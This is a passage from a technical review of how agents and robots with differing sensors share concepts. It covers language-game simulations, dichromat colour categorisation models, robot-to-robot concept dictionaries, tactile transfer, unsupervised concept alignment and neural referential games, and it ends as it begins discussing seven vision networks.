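To create mixed-sensor populations, Botoko Ekila and colleagues gave each agent 19 or 10 randomly selected channels out of 20. For comparison, they ran populations in which all agents had the same random selection. The table gives averages over 10 runs, plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Channels per agent | Communicative success | Linguistic coherence | Words in use per agent |
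|---|---|---|---|
| 19, the same for all | 99.66% ± 0.12 | 93.75% ± 1.26 | 46.34 ± 3.62 |
| 19, different for each | 98.47% ± 1.33 | 89.73% ± 3.62 | 48.25 ± 2.68 |
| 10, the same for all | 99.60% ± 0.42 | 92.82% ± 2.93 | 47.33 ± 6.35 |
| 10, different for each | 85.55% ± 9.54 | 59.00% ± 14.54 | 52.68 ± 8.23 |

Agents with the same 10 channels did almost as well as agents with all 20, so 10 are enough to talk about these objects. The loss in the bottom row must therefore come from the mismatch between agents' channels. Those agents also used more words, which Botoko Ekila and colleagues attribute to each agent preferring words that suit its own sensors. The large spread suggests that some draws of channels worked much better than others.

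Two agents that each have a random 10 of the 20 channels share five on average, and between three and seven in about 98% of cases. Any particular channel has a 1 in 1,024 chance of belonging to all 10 agents, so about 98% of populations have no channel that every agent has. The populations still succeeded in 85.55% of games, compared with about 18% expected from guessing.

Correlated channels help explain this. Two of the three channels behind "demoxu", an object's area and the share of the image it covers, differ only by a constant factor. An agent that measures only area can therefore link "demoxu" to the same objects as one that measures only the share, because the factor cancels out, as it does when readings are rescaled. The third channel, the area of the bounding box, is a less exact substitute because it also depends on shape.

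Such overlaps make a property much easier to share. If each agent has 10 channels and only one channel measures the property, both agents can detect it in a quarter of pairs. If any of three channels can measure it, each agent has a 90% chance of having at least one of them, and both agents can detect it in 80% of pairs.

Words for widely detectable properties should then get higher entrenchment scores. Suppose a listener that cannot detect a property guesses correctly 18% of the time. When a speaker that can detect the property uses a word for it, the word will succeed in about 59% of games if one channel measures the property and 91% if three do. Each success adds 0.1 to the word's score and each failure subtracts 0.1, so the speaker's score for the word rises more than four times as fast with three channels as with one. Botoko Ekila and colleagues don't report which channels the surviving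 words depended on, which would show whether this happened.

A correlation can also hold only in the scenes the agents happen to see. In a separate experiment, Botoko Ekila and colleagues used the same biased scenes as Nevens and colleagues, in which cubes had one set of colours and cylinders had another, which included red. They then swapped the sets. Success was 99.63% on new scenes with the old colours and 99.62% after the swap, and coherence hardly changed either. But these agents had all 20 channels, so they could learn colour words from colour. An agent without colour channels might have linked "red" to cylinders, which would often have worked until the swap. It would then have failed like robot C, which had used weight as a substitute for colour. The researchers did not test biased scenes with missing channels.

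### Sensors that fail after the agents have learned

In another experiment, the agents started with all 20 channels. After 500,000 games, each agent lost 1 or 10 channels, chosen at random for each agent. Success and coherence dropped immediately. The agents then used more words for a while, and both measures partly recovered.

The drop depends on how a concept's weight is spread across channels. If the agent with the word "small" loses its size channel, only hue remains, and its share of the total weight rises from 10% to 100%. Object A now scores 0.14 and object B scores 1, so the agent points to the wrong object until it has adjusted its weights or learned another word. "Demoxu" is less vulnerable because all three of its size channels had full weight. An agent that loses 10 channels at random has a 50% chance of losing the only channel of a specialised word, but about a 10% chance of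 losing all three channels of "demoxu".

Agents whose sensors have failed are in the same position as the mixed-sensor populations, except that they once had every channel. The table compares the two.

| Condition | Communicative success | Linguistic coherence | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost 1 channel | 98.31% ± 1.67 | 90.15% ± 2.99 | 47.05 ± 3.82 |
| Always lacked 1 channel | 98.47% ± 1.33 | 89.73% ± 3.62 | 48.25 ± 2.68 |
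| Lost 10 channels | 89.95% ± 4.28 | 66.61% ± 7.55 | 47.72 ± 3.20 |
| Always lacked 10 channels | 85.55% ± 9.54 | 59.00% ± 14.54 | 52.68 ± 8.23 |

With one channel lost, success was slightly lower, at 98.31% against 98.47%, and the differences on all three measures are small compared with the spread between runs. Botoko Ekila and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the agents that lost channels did better on all three measures (they count a smaller vocabulary as better).

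With 10 channels lost, the ranges in the table overlap too, but the evidence for a benefit is better. The ranges describe individual runs, and the average of 10 runs is less uncertain than any one of them. The difference in success is 4.4 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error (the uncertainty from having only 10 runs of each). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in roughly one comparison out of 50. The differences in coherence and vocabulary size are at least as clear. The agents that lost channels also had only half as many games to adapt to their reduced sensors, so extra practice is unlikely to explain their advantage.

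The benefit is plausible because agents with identical sensors can settle on a vocabulary before the mismatch begins. They also keep a mean and a deviation for every channel, even those with little weight. An agent that has lost its area channel may still know what bounding box to expect for "demoxu" and only need to learn to rely on it.

### People who see colours differently

People also share words despite differences in their sensors. Most people have three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells behind colour vision. Dichromats lack one type, so they can tell fewer colours apart. Some other people have all three types, but one responds to a shifted range of wavelengths. Komarova and Jameson (2008) report in *Population heterogeneity and color stimulus heterogeneity in agent-based color categorization* that colour deficiencies affect about 8% of men of European descent and 0.4% of women.

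Dichromats use the same basic colour words as everyone else. Wachtler, the vision researcher who criticised Steels and Belpaeme's colour experiment, thinks they do this by combining the wavelength of light with its brightness. Brightness would then be a correlated channel, much as the bounding box is for an agent that cannot measure area. Brightness can't completely replace the missing cone, because some reds and greens look identical to a dichromat. Wachtler reports that dichromats' colour categories cover considerably different regions from other people's, and that many people with colour deficiencies discover their condition only when they take a test.

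More recent studies also find that colour words work well for people with colour deficiencies. In *“Red-Green” or “Brown-Green” Dichromats?*, dichromats named most colours accurately and knew fairly well which ones they confused. Martin and Gegenfurtner (2024), in *Color categories in color anomalous trichromats and dichromats*, report that people with colour deficiencies tend to have similar categories to people with typical vision, even when they are much less sensitive to differences between red and green. These findings are more favourable than Wachtler's.

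Wachtler cited dichromats as evidence against the culturalist view that talking shapes colour categories. If communication about colour were that important, he argued, dichromats would be constantly frustrated, because they can never match other people's categories. By contrast, the colour researcher Jameson argued in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that people learn the accepted words through social interaction, even when they cannot perceive the distinctions behind them. She cited a society in which many people see no colour at all but still share colour categories with their neighbours. She also objected that Steels and Belpaeme had given all their agents the same colour perception, and predicted that even minor differences in perception could change their results.

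Jameson and the mathematician Komarova then tested this prediction. Their 100 agents named the 85 coloured caps of a standard test of colour vision, which form a circle of hues. In each game, two agents named the same two caps. The rules rewarded them for agreeing with each other, and for giving caps the same name if they were close on the circle and different names if they were far apart.

The differences between agents came from real people's mistakes on the test. Agents with typical vision had an 8% chance of mistaking a cap for one of its neighbours. Dichromat agents also confused caps within two stretches of the circle and mixed up three pairs of caps that lie far apart on it. Agents modelled on people who lack the long-wavelength cone, for example, confused caps 9 and 29 half of the time.

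Jameson and Komarova (2009), in *Evolutionary models of color categorization. I. Population categorization systems*, began with populations of identical agents. Agents with typical vision divided the circle into four or five categories of about equal size, but the borders fell in different places in every run. Random mistakes only made the agents disagree a little more near the borders. Populations of only dichromats formed similar categories with predictable borders. When agents without the long-wavelength cone formed four categories, they almost always put the borders near caps 8, 30, 52 and 74. The borders fell outside the stretches where these agents confused neighbouring caps, and tended to fall on pairs of more distant caps that they mixed up.

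In *Evolutionary models of color categorization. II. Realistic observer models and population heterogeneity*, Jameson and Komarova mixed dichromats with agents that had typical vision. A single dichromat among 99 agents with typical vision made some category borders more common than others over 5,000 runs, and these borders lay close to those of the all-dichromat populations. The mixed populations still agreed on categories that were close to the best possible, including when the mix roughly matched the proportions found in people of European descent.

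One agent in a hundred can have this much influence because every position of the borders is equally good for agents with typical vision, so a slight push is enough to decide where the borders go. Typical human vision is more sensitive to some differences in hue than to others, so the simulation probably exaggerates the influence of dichromats on human languages. Jameson and Komarova interpret the result more generally to mean that populations tend to avoid drawing borders between colours that some of their members confuse. They also describe the categories as serving the whole population and not just the majority.

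They conclude that random errors hardly matter while systematic differences matter a lot. This seems to be the reverse of the result with the blocks, where a systematic offset had no effect and random noise did a good deal of harm. However, the random errors on the colour test were tiny, each moving a cap by one place out of 85. The systematic differences were also of another kind, because an offset leaves all the objects as distinct as they were, while a missing cone makes some colours look the same, much as a missing channel does.

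De Greeff and Belpaeme (2011), in *The development of shared meaning within different embodiments*, also report that simulated agents with different colour perception can come to share colour categories by talking. Jameson and Komarova's simulations do not include brightness, which Wachtler thinks dichromats use as an extra cue, because the caps of the colour test differ almost entirely in hue. Real dichromats may therefore manage better than the simulated ones in everyday life, where a ripe tomato and a leaf usually differ in more than colour.

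## Translating between concepts that agents have already learned

A population needs thousands of games to build a shared vocabulary, and an agent that already has working concepts still has to learn the group's words from scratch. The alternative is to let each agent learn alone and then match its concepts with another agent's, which produces a kind of dictionary between their private languages.

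### A dictionary for two cameras

Kira, who found that robots could not use copied colour concepts, also built such a dictionary for two wheeled Pioneer robots, one with a cheap webcam and the other with a camcorder. Kira drove them around a laboratory, and each learned five colour categories (brown, black, blue, grey and white) from pictures of the same objects, such as recycling bins and computers.

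Each category was a Gaussian mixture of up to three bell-shaped clusters in a colour space. A reading's membership in a category, from 0 to 1, depends on how close the reading is to the nearest cluster. With several clusters, one category can cover quite different readings, such as those from a blue bin in bright light and in shadow. The table shows how often each robot correctly named the colour in a new picture.

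| Robot | With its own categories | With the other robot's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Camcorder | 79.7% | 21.9% |

Guessing among five colours would succeed 20% of the time, so the borrowed categories were useless. One reason was that the camcorder made colours duller.

To find out which categories correspond, Kira used a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each of robot A's categories and a column for each of robot B's.

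1. Both robots look at the same object, and each works out the object's membership in all its own categories.
2. Robot A finds the category in which the object has the highest membership. This decides which row to update.
3. For each of robot B's categories, the program takes the smaller of the two robots' memberships and divides it by robot A's.
4. After many objects, each cell holds the average of these ratios. The highest value in a row gives the translation of that category.

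If the object has a membership of 0.8 in robot A's "white", 0.6 in robot B's "white" and 0.4 in robot B's "grey", the ratios are 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for "white" and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for "grey". The English colour names are for the reader, since the robots have only arbitrary labels for their categories.

The first step requires what Kira calls a shared context, in which both robots look at the same object. If robot A looked at a white wall while robot B looked at a brown crate, the table would link "white" to "brown". The robots don't need to share a viewing angle or the same kind of feature channels. In this test, robot A described colours by their red, green and blue content, and robot B by hue, saturation and brightness. The table shows the result from the webcam robot's side.

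| Webcam robot | Brown | Black | Blue | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Blue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grey | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The highest value in every row is in the column for the matching colour, so the procedure translated all five colours correctly. It also translated all the texture categories correctly. White was the closest to being mistranslated, because some of the white objects were dirty and some of the grey ones were light. Combining this table with the one from the camcorder robot's side made the match much clearer, with 0.27 for white and 0.04 for grey.

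Kira made the task easier than it would be for robots on their own by hand-picking pictures in which both robots saw the same object and cutting the objects out of the background by hand. It also helped that the two robots had the same five colours to match. Kira set no minimum value for a match, so a category without a counterpart would still have received a translation.

### When only some categories match

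Kira (2010), in *Inter-Robot Transfer Learning for Perceptual Classification*, tested robots whose categories only partly overlapped. An Amigobot had a wireless camera, and a Pioneer had a webcam and a laser range finder. Both could learn categories of colour and texture, but only the Pioneer could learn "round", "flat", "small" and "large", which relied on the laser.

The robots then learned to recognise 34 real objects, such as whiteboards, crates and trash cans. Each object's classifier (a program that decides whether something belongs to a class) used memberships in these general categories as its input. To pass on what it knew about crates, a robot could send its crate classifier and use the dictionary to translate the inputs. The receiver treated any category it lacked as missing information. Ten dictionary entries were enough for all 34 objects, and would have been enough for many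 more.

The confusion matrix matched eight of the Amigobot's ten categories correctly, based on up to 30 pictures of each object. The mistakes came from textures that tended to occur together on the same objects. When Kira steered the robots to face the same object instead of choosing pictures afterwards, the robots collected only 64 shared views and matched five of the ten categories correctly. Using 64 hand-picked pictures gave about the same result, so the small amount of data probably mattered more than the steering.

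Using the Pioneer's classifiers and no examples of its own, the Amigobot found an average of 74.0% of the pictures of each object, and 73.7% of its identifications were correct. When it learned alone from five pictures, it found 53.8%, and 37.2% of its identifications were correct. Classifiers that used raw colour values also transferred well, but only when both robots described colour the same way. When one robot used red, green and blue and the other used hue, saturation and brightness, the Amigobot did worse with these classifiers than it would have done without them. Classifiers based on the categories worked as well as before.

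Sometimes one robot's category covers two of the other's. Kira (2010) simulated this in a doctoral thesis, *Communication and Alignment of Grounded Symbolic Knowledge among Heterogeneous Robots*, by merging categories on one robot. Merging more categories raised the variation of information, a measure of how differently two systems divide up the same things, and made the transferred concepts perform worse. A robot that estimated in advance how well the other would recognise each concept, and used this to choose which one to send, did significantly better than one that chose at random.

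### Looking at the same thing

Establishing the shared context takes the most effort in this method, and other researchers have tried different ways of doing it. Jung and Zelinsky (2000), in *Grounded symbolic communication between heterogeneous cooperating robots*, built two cleaning robots, one that could sweep up small pieces and reach into corners and another that could only vacuum up larger piles. The robots followed each other around the room and agreed on symbols for places, so that one could tell the other where to go. As Kira points out, this requires robots to learn in the same place under the same conditions. With a dictionary, they can learn separately and only need to meet afterwards.

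Robots with different sensors can also match their symbols by pointing at objects. *Robot–Robot Gesturing for Anchoring Representations* describes a method for planning how they do this. A gesture can be ambiguous if two objects stand close together, and moving to a better position takes effort, so the method looks for the plan that needs the least effort while allowing for misunderstandings. The paper demonstrates the method on two dissimilar robots. In its simulations, there were many plans that no small change could improve but that were not the best, so a planner could easily settle for a poor one.

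### Touch and sound

Pictures are fairly easy to compare because two cameras record the same light, but touch depends much more on the robot's body. In *Transferring Implicit Knowledge of Non-Visual Object Properties Across Heterogeneous Robot Morphologies* (Tatiya, Francis and Sinapov, 2022), two robot arms, a Baxter and a UR5, handled 95 closed containers that differed in weight and held rice, glass marbles or other contents. Each arm grasped, shook, dropped and otherwise handled every container five times, recording sounds, forces and the effort in its joints. Baxter has seven joints and the UR5 has six, so even their feature vectors had different lengths.

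The researchers compared two ways of passing on what one arm had learned. The first used a network to translate one robot's readings into those the other would have had. The second moved both robots' readings into a new common space, in which readings of the same kind of object lay close together. Both methods helped a robot that had handled few containers, but the common space worked better. In the hardest test, where the UR5 had to recognise contents, its accuracy averaged 71 percentage points below the target with translated readings and 42 points below with the common space. The target was high because it came from a UR5 that had handled all 95 containers, including those used in the test.

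The two arms could also be linked through different containers of the same weight, though this worked less well in the common space (for weight, the gap to the target grew from 45 to 52 points). However, someone must already know that both containers weigh 50 g, so the method still needs a shared label in place of a shared object.

Recent work has mostly followed the common-space approach, with much more data. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer*, recorded 1.6 million pairs of simultaneous readings from four touch sensors. Each sensor has its own encoder feeding a shared network, and the system can adapt to sensors that were not in the original data. *TactX* (2026) connects sensors that differ more, detecting touch by electrical resistance, by magnetism or with a camera. A robot that had learned to plug in a connector or wipe a board with one kind of sensor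 could do the same task with another without retraining.

According to *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026), transfer is easiest to another unit of the same sensor model, harder to a camera-based sensor of another design, and hardest to a sensor that works without a camera. The common layer can also consist of physical quantities instead of a learned space. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes systems that convert each sensor's readings into quantities such as contact force, which any robot can use. Both approaches mostly concern sensors on otherwise similar robots. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) reports that convincing transfer without retraining is still largely absent between robots that differ in body, movement, sensors and actions all at once.

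### Matching concepts by their distances

All these methods require at least some moments when both agents perceive the same object, or objects that someone knows to be alike. Concepts can sometimes be matched without these shared examples. If two agents have learned about the same world, the distances between one agent's concepts may resemble the distances between the other's, and this resemblance can show which concepts correspond.

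Suppose robot A has learned four colour concepts, P, Q, R and S, with typical redness values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Robot D measures how much green light a block reflects, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has four concepts with typical values of 60 for w, 90 for x, 20 for y and 80 for z. Nobody knows which concepts match, and comparing the values directly would be misleading, since red blocks give high values for robot A and low values for robot D. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible dictionaries that pair the concepts one to one.

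Each robot can list the distance from each of its concepts to the other three. Dividing robot D's distances by 100 puts them on robot A's scale.

| Robot A's concept | Distances to the others | Robot D's concept | Distances to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | x | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Q | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | z | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 |
| R | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | w | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| S | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | y | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 |

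Each concept has a different set of distances to the other concepts, so only one dictionary preserves every distance. For example, swapping the translations of P and Q would make four of the six distances wrong by 0.1 each.

Now suppose the four concepts are evenly spaced, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for robot A and at 90, 70, 50 and 30 for robot D. For robot A, the two outer concepts have the same set of distances to the other three (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), and so do the two inner ones (0.2, 0.2 and 0.4). Two dictionaries now fit perfectly, each the reverse of the other. The wrong one mistranslates every concept, and more precise measurements would not help to choose between them.

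More dictionaries fit when the concepts are arranged more symmetrically. With two channels, four concepts could lie at the corners of a square, and 8 of the 24 dictionaries would fit. If all four were equally far from each other, all 24 would fit. One known matching pair is enough to identify the right dictionary for the evenly spaced row, while the square needs two pairs, from corners that are not diagonally opposite.

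### An algorithm and its limits

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that if a concept's meaning depends on a person's other concepts, two people with different beliefs could never share one. They replied that the concepts only have to correspond, meaning that they play equivalent roles in the two people's conceptual systems.

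Their algorithm gives every possible pair of concepts a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. In each round, a pair gains strength from other pairs that are consistent with it and loses strength to pairs that share one of its concepts. The support for pairing *q* in the first system with *x* in the second is as follows.

R(q, x) = Σ exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

The sum runs over every other concept *r* in the first system and *y* in the second. D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, C is the current strength of a pair, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of concepts in the two systems. In the example, the pair P–x gets full support from Q–z, because P is 0.1 from Q and x is 0.1 from z. It gets less from Q–w, because w is 0.3 from x, which multiplies the support by exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. As the strength of Q–z grows, so does its support for P–x.

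Because the pairs influence each other, the algorithm can resolve some cases that look ambiguous. In one test with five concepts, two of them had the same set of distances to the others. The algorithm told them apart every time because it also used the distances among those others. This doesn't help with the evenly spaced row, where all the distances are the same in reverse.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm by scattering points at random, copying them and adding a little noise to each copy's position. With noise of 0.3%, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the tests with 3 points, but in 74% with 5 and 92% with 15. More concepts help because each one can be identified by more distances. But with noise of 0.6%, the rate for 15 points was only 17%. This is still far above chance (less than one in a trillion), but two agents with different sensors would surely differ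 by more than 0.6%.

Knowing one correct pair in advance helped the algorithm find others. With 15 points and 0.6% noise, it found 31% of the correct pairs on average without this help. If the known pair had helped only with itself, that figure could have risen to at most 35.6%, but the actual improvement was much larger.

### Words, pictures and colours

Random points may be easier or harder to match than real concepts. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) used real data to study how children might learn words for things that nobody names for them. They built separate systems of concepts from large collections of text, labelled images and labelled sounds. They measured how well the distances in two systems agreed under many possible dictionaries, most of them partly wrong.

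The agreement reliably indicated the dictionary's accuracy only when there were many concepts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for 10 concepts, 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300. In small systems, a wrong dictionary often had higher agreement than the right one. Adding a third system helped, and so did using the words that children learn first. Roads and Love also found that confusions between similar concepts are the hardest to detect. Confusing two concepts of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, reduced the agreement by an average of only 0.16%, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin.

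Their result shows that the information needed for translation exists, but not how to find the right dictionary, because they knew the answer in advance and compared it only with a sample of the alternatives. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, point out that the number of possible dictionaries grows so fast with the number of concepts that a leading commercial solver fails even with fewer than 30. They developed a faster approximate method and used it to match categories of pictures with categories of text.

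Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied the idea to people. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness to judge the similarity of pairs of colours from a set of 93. They then tried to match the colours of one group of 128 people with those of another, using only the similarity judgements within each group. They used Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which searches for a plan Γ that minimises the following sum.

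Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between colours *i* and *j* for the first group, and D′_kl is the distance between *k* and *l* for the second. Γ_ik is how strongly the plan matches *i* to *k*. The sum is small if colours that are close for the first group match colours that are close for the second. The plan can match one colour partly to several others, so the method doesn't have to choose a single dictionary from the start.

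| Groups compared | Colours matched correctly | True match among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Between typical and colour-blind groups, the match was close to chance, even though the distances between colours in the two groups had a correlation of 0.66 in one example. Reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others, and this local difference was probably enough to make the matching fail. Representational similarity analysis, which assumes we already know which colour is which, would have suggested that the groups were fairly similar.

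Yet colour-blind people use colour words quite successfully with everyone else, as the previous section described. They hear the words applied to particular objects, so they don't need to match their colour concepts to other people's from the distances between colours alone. Kawakita and colleagues' experiment compared groups, not individuals. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each.

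### A rough match from very large collections

Large neural networks provide many more items to match than people's judgements do. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched networks for images with separate networks for text, without any known pairs of pictures and captions. Their method first groups each network's items into 30 clusters and matches the clusters across networks by comparing the distances between them, which gives a rough match between the two spaces. It then alternates between pairing each picture with a caption and rotating one space to bring the pairs closer together.

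On average, 15% of the captions ended up closer to a picture than the picture's true caption did, compared with 50% by chance. For a network trained on 400 million picture–caption pairs, the figure is 0.06%. The new method therefore usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. Jha and colleagues' earlier method for translating between text networks did hardly better than chance.

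A few known pairs improved the result, as they did for Goldstone and Rogosky. With up to 20 pairs, the new method's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of its best competitor. Most competitors needed 100 to 500 pairs to do as well as the new method did with none. But matching works well only if the two systems arrange their concepts similarly, and the usual ways of checking this require known pairs. An agent with no shared examples therefore can't reliably tell a good matching from a bad one.

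### Dictionaries or a common vocabulary

Each pair of agents needs its own dictionary, so *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dictionaries. With a common space, like the one for the robot arms, each agent needs only one mapping. The table compares both approaches with a shared vocabulary built through language games.

| Method | Mappings for 10 agents | Mappings for 100 agents | To add an agent to the 100 |
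|---|---|---|---|
| A dictionary for each pair | 45 | 4,950 | 100 new dictionaries |
| A common space | 10 | 100 | 1 new mapping |
| A shared vocabulary | None | None | The newcomer learns the words |

The number of shared views grows more slowly than the number of dictionaries, because ten robots that look at the same crate add an example to all 45 dictionaries. Engineers could also choose one robot as an interpreter and build only nine dictionaries. But if each dictionary gets eight categories out of ten right, a message that passes through two of them would be correct only about 64% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The interpreter also couldn't pass on anything it can't perceive, so if it has only a camera, two robots that weigh objects couldn't use it to talk about weight.

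A few robots that already have good concepts can build a dictionary between them from few examples. Kira's robots needed 75 pictures each to match five colours, whereas the agents that invented "demoxu" needed tens of thousands of games. This is partly because Kira's robots had already learned their categories with human help, and people had chosen the same colours for both robots.

A dictionary also leaves the concepts as they are. If robot A's "grey" includes bluish objects that robot B calls "blue", no single translation of "grey" is right. In a language game, the resulting misunderstandings would lead robot B to adjust its concept, but that concept would then depend partly on how others use the word, even if the old one suited robot B's own work better.

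## Neural agents trained together with different senses

Kira's robots learned their categories separately and matched them afterwards. Neural network researchers often train two agents together from the start instead, so that one agent's messages develop alongside the other's interpretation of them. The two agents may have different encoders, or even different senses.

### The referential game for neural networks

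A neural referential game is much like a language game, but the agents learn differently. A sender produces a message about a target, such as a picture of a dog, and a receiver has to pick the target from a set that also includes other pictures, called distractors. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) use a typical version in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*.

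1. The sender's encoder turns the target into a feature vector, and a small communication layer turns this vector into a message of 16 or 64 numbers.
2. The receiver's own encoder and communication layers turn each candidate into a vector of the same length as the message.
3. The receiver computes the cosine similarity between the message and each candidate's vector, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
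4. It divides each similarity by 0.1, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the total over all candidates. This gives each candidate a probability.
5. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the target's probability as the error, and adjusts the communication layers of both agents to reduce it.

Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for the target and 0.8 and 0.2 for two distractors. The probabilities are then 73%, 27% and 0.1%, and the error is 0.31. If training lowers the first distractor's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the target's probability rises to 98% and the error falls to 0.02.

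Step 5 breaks the rule that agents exchange only word forms. Because the message consists of continuous numbers, the program can calculate how a small change in each number would have changed the receiver's error, and it uses the result to correct the sender. So the sender learns from calculations made inside the receiver, whereas a speaker in a language game learns only whether the listener succeeded.

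Such corrections cannot pass through a discrete symbol. Researchers either replace the symbol with a smooth approximation during training or give both agents the same reward after each success, which makes them more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. Both methods train the two agents on a single objective. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, object that symbols may then become useful through optimisation for that objective, without being grounded in what each agent perceives.

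### Agents that agreed but lost the pictures

Bouchacourt and Baroni had already found evidence for this worry in 2018. In *How agents see things*, they repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver looked at the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender chose one of 100 symbols to indicate the target photograph, and both agents received a reward if the receiver picked it. A network trained to recognise objects had first processed the photographs, so the agents started with good information about what the pictures showed.

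Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve this information. They checked with representational similarity analysis. The table shows the average correlations after training.

| Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 that learned to communicate | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 that failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The successful agents came to represent the pictures in almost identical ways, but these representations no longer closely matched the input. Two avocado pictures had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

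On average, pictures of the same kind of thing became less alike to the agents. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that the agents stopped noticing the differences between avocados because they never had to tell one from another. In that case, the pictures should have become more alike.

The agents also succeeded on 95% of pairs of random noise patterns, where guessing would give 50%. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of the two patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests its symbols worked more like "the brighter one" than like "beaver". Showing the agents different photographs of the same two things, so they could not rely on shared details, helped only a little. The agents still succeeded on noise 87% of the time, and they learned to communicate in only 19 of 100 runs.

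### Why success does not require sensible categories

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the goal of the game allows such results. Suppose a sender assigns each picture to one of 100 symbols at random, and a receiver has memorised the assignment. With one distractor, the receiver fails only if both pictures have the same symbol and it guesses wrong. Its success rate is therefore 1 − ½ Σ P(*m*)², where P(*m*) is the share of pictures assigned to symbol *m*.

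success = 1 − ½ Σ P(m)²

If the sender uses all 100 symbols equally often, the sum is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, and the success rate is 99.5%. The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a symbol that covers beavers raises the success rate no more than one that covers an equally large, arbitrary mixture of beavers, bayonets and telephones.

The result changes if the receiver has to reconstruct the target from the message and the error is the distance between the target and its reconstruction. The best reconstruction for a symbol is the average of all the inputs that share it, so the error is smallest when those inputs are close together. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code groups similar inputs in this case, if the receiver has unlimited ability and at least one sensible code exists.

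Real networks cannot easily memorise arbitrary groupings, so the proof shows which groupings the goal permits, not which ones training will produce. In experiments with images of simple shapes, inputs that shared a message varied 18% less than random groups of the same sizes when the agents had to pick the target, and 48% less when they had to reconstruct it. The agents trained to pick the target therefore formed somewhat sensible groups. They also found the target among 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the agents trained on reconstruction.

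### Attempts to keep the pictures in the messages

One remedy is to keep the agents from seeing exactly the same thing. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained agents on 1.3 million photographs with a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols. The receiver had to pick out the target picture from among 127 distractors, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In some runs, they cropped, recoloured and blurred each picture separately for the sender and the receiver.

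| Training condition | Success on photographs | Success on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same view, one vision network used by both | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Same view, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Different views, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Different views made the game harder, but the agents' symbols matched object categories better, and the agents could no longer communicate about noise. Some symbols stood for recognisable themes, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. Giving the agents separate vision networks also halved their success on noise, even when they saw identical pictures. Some difference in perception can therefore help, because it discourages codes that depend on details only identical viewers can share.

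Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found that the drift recurred when both agents used DINOv2, a more recent vision network. They added a training penalty for any divergence between the agents' similarity judgements, or between those judgements and the network's. This stopped the drift without reducing success on ordinary photographs, but the agents still did better than chance on noise and did not improve on difficult pairs, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Agents can evidently represent pictures faithfully without using that information in their messages. The penalty also requires direct access to both agents' private representations, so agents that exchange only words could not use it.

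### Seven vision networks

Most agents in these experiments had the same kind of vision. Mahaut and colleagues wanted to know whether robots or self-driving cars from different manufacturers could refer to the same objects, so they built agents on seven existing vision networks. The networks differed in architecture and training data, and one had learned without labels. The researchers kept the networks fixed and trained only the much smaller communication layers. The agents practised on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, always with 63 distractors.

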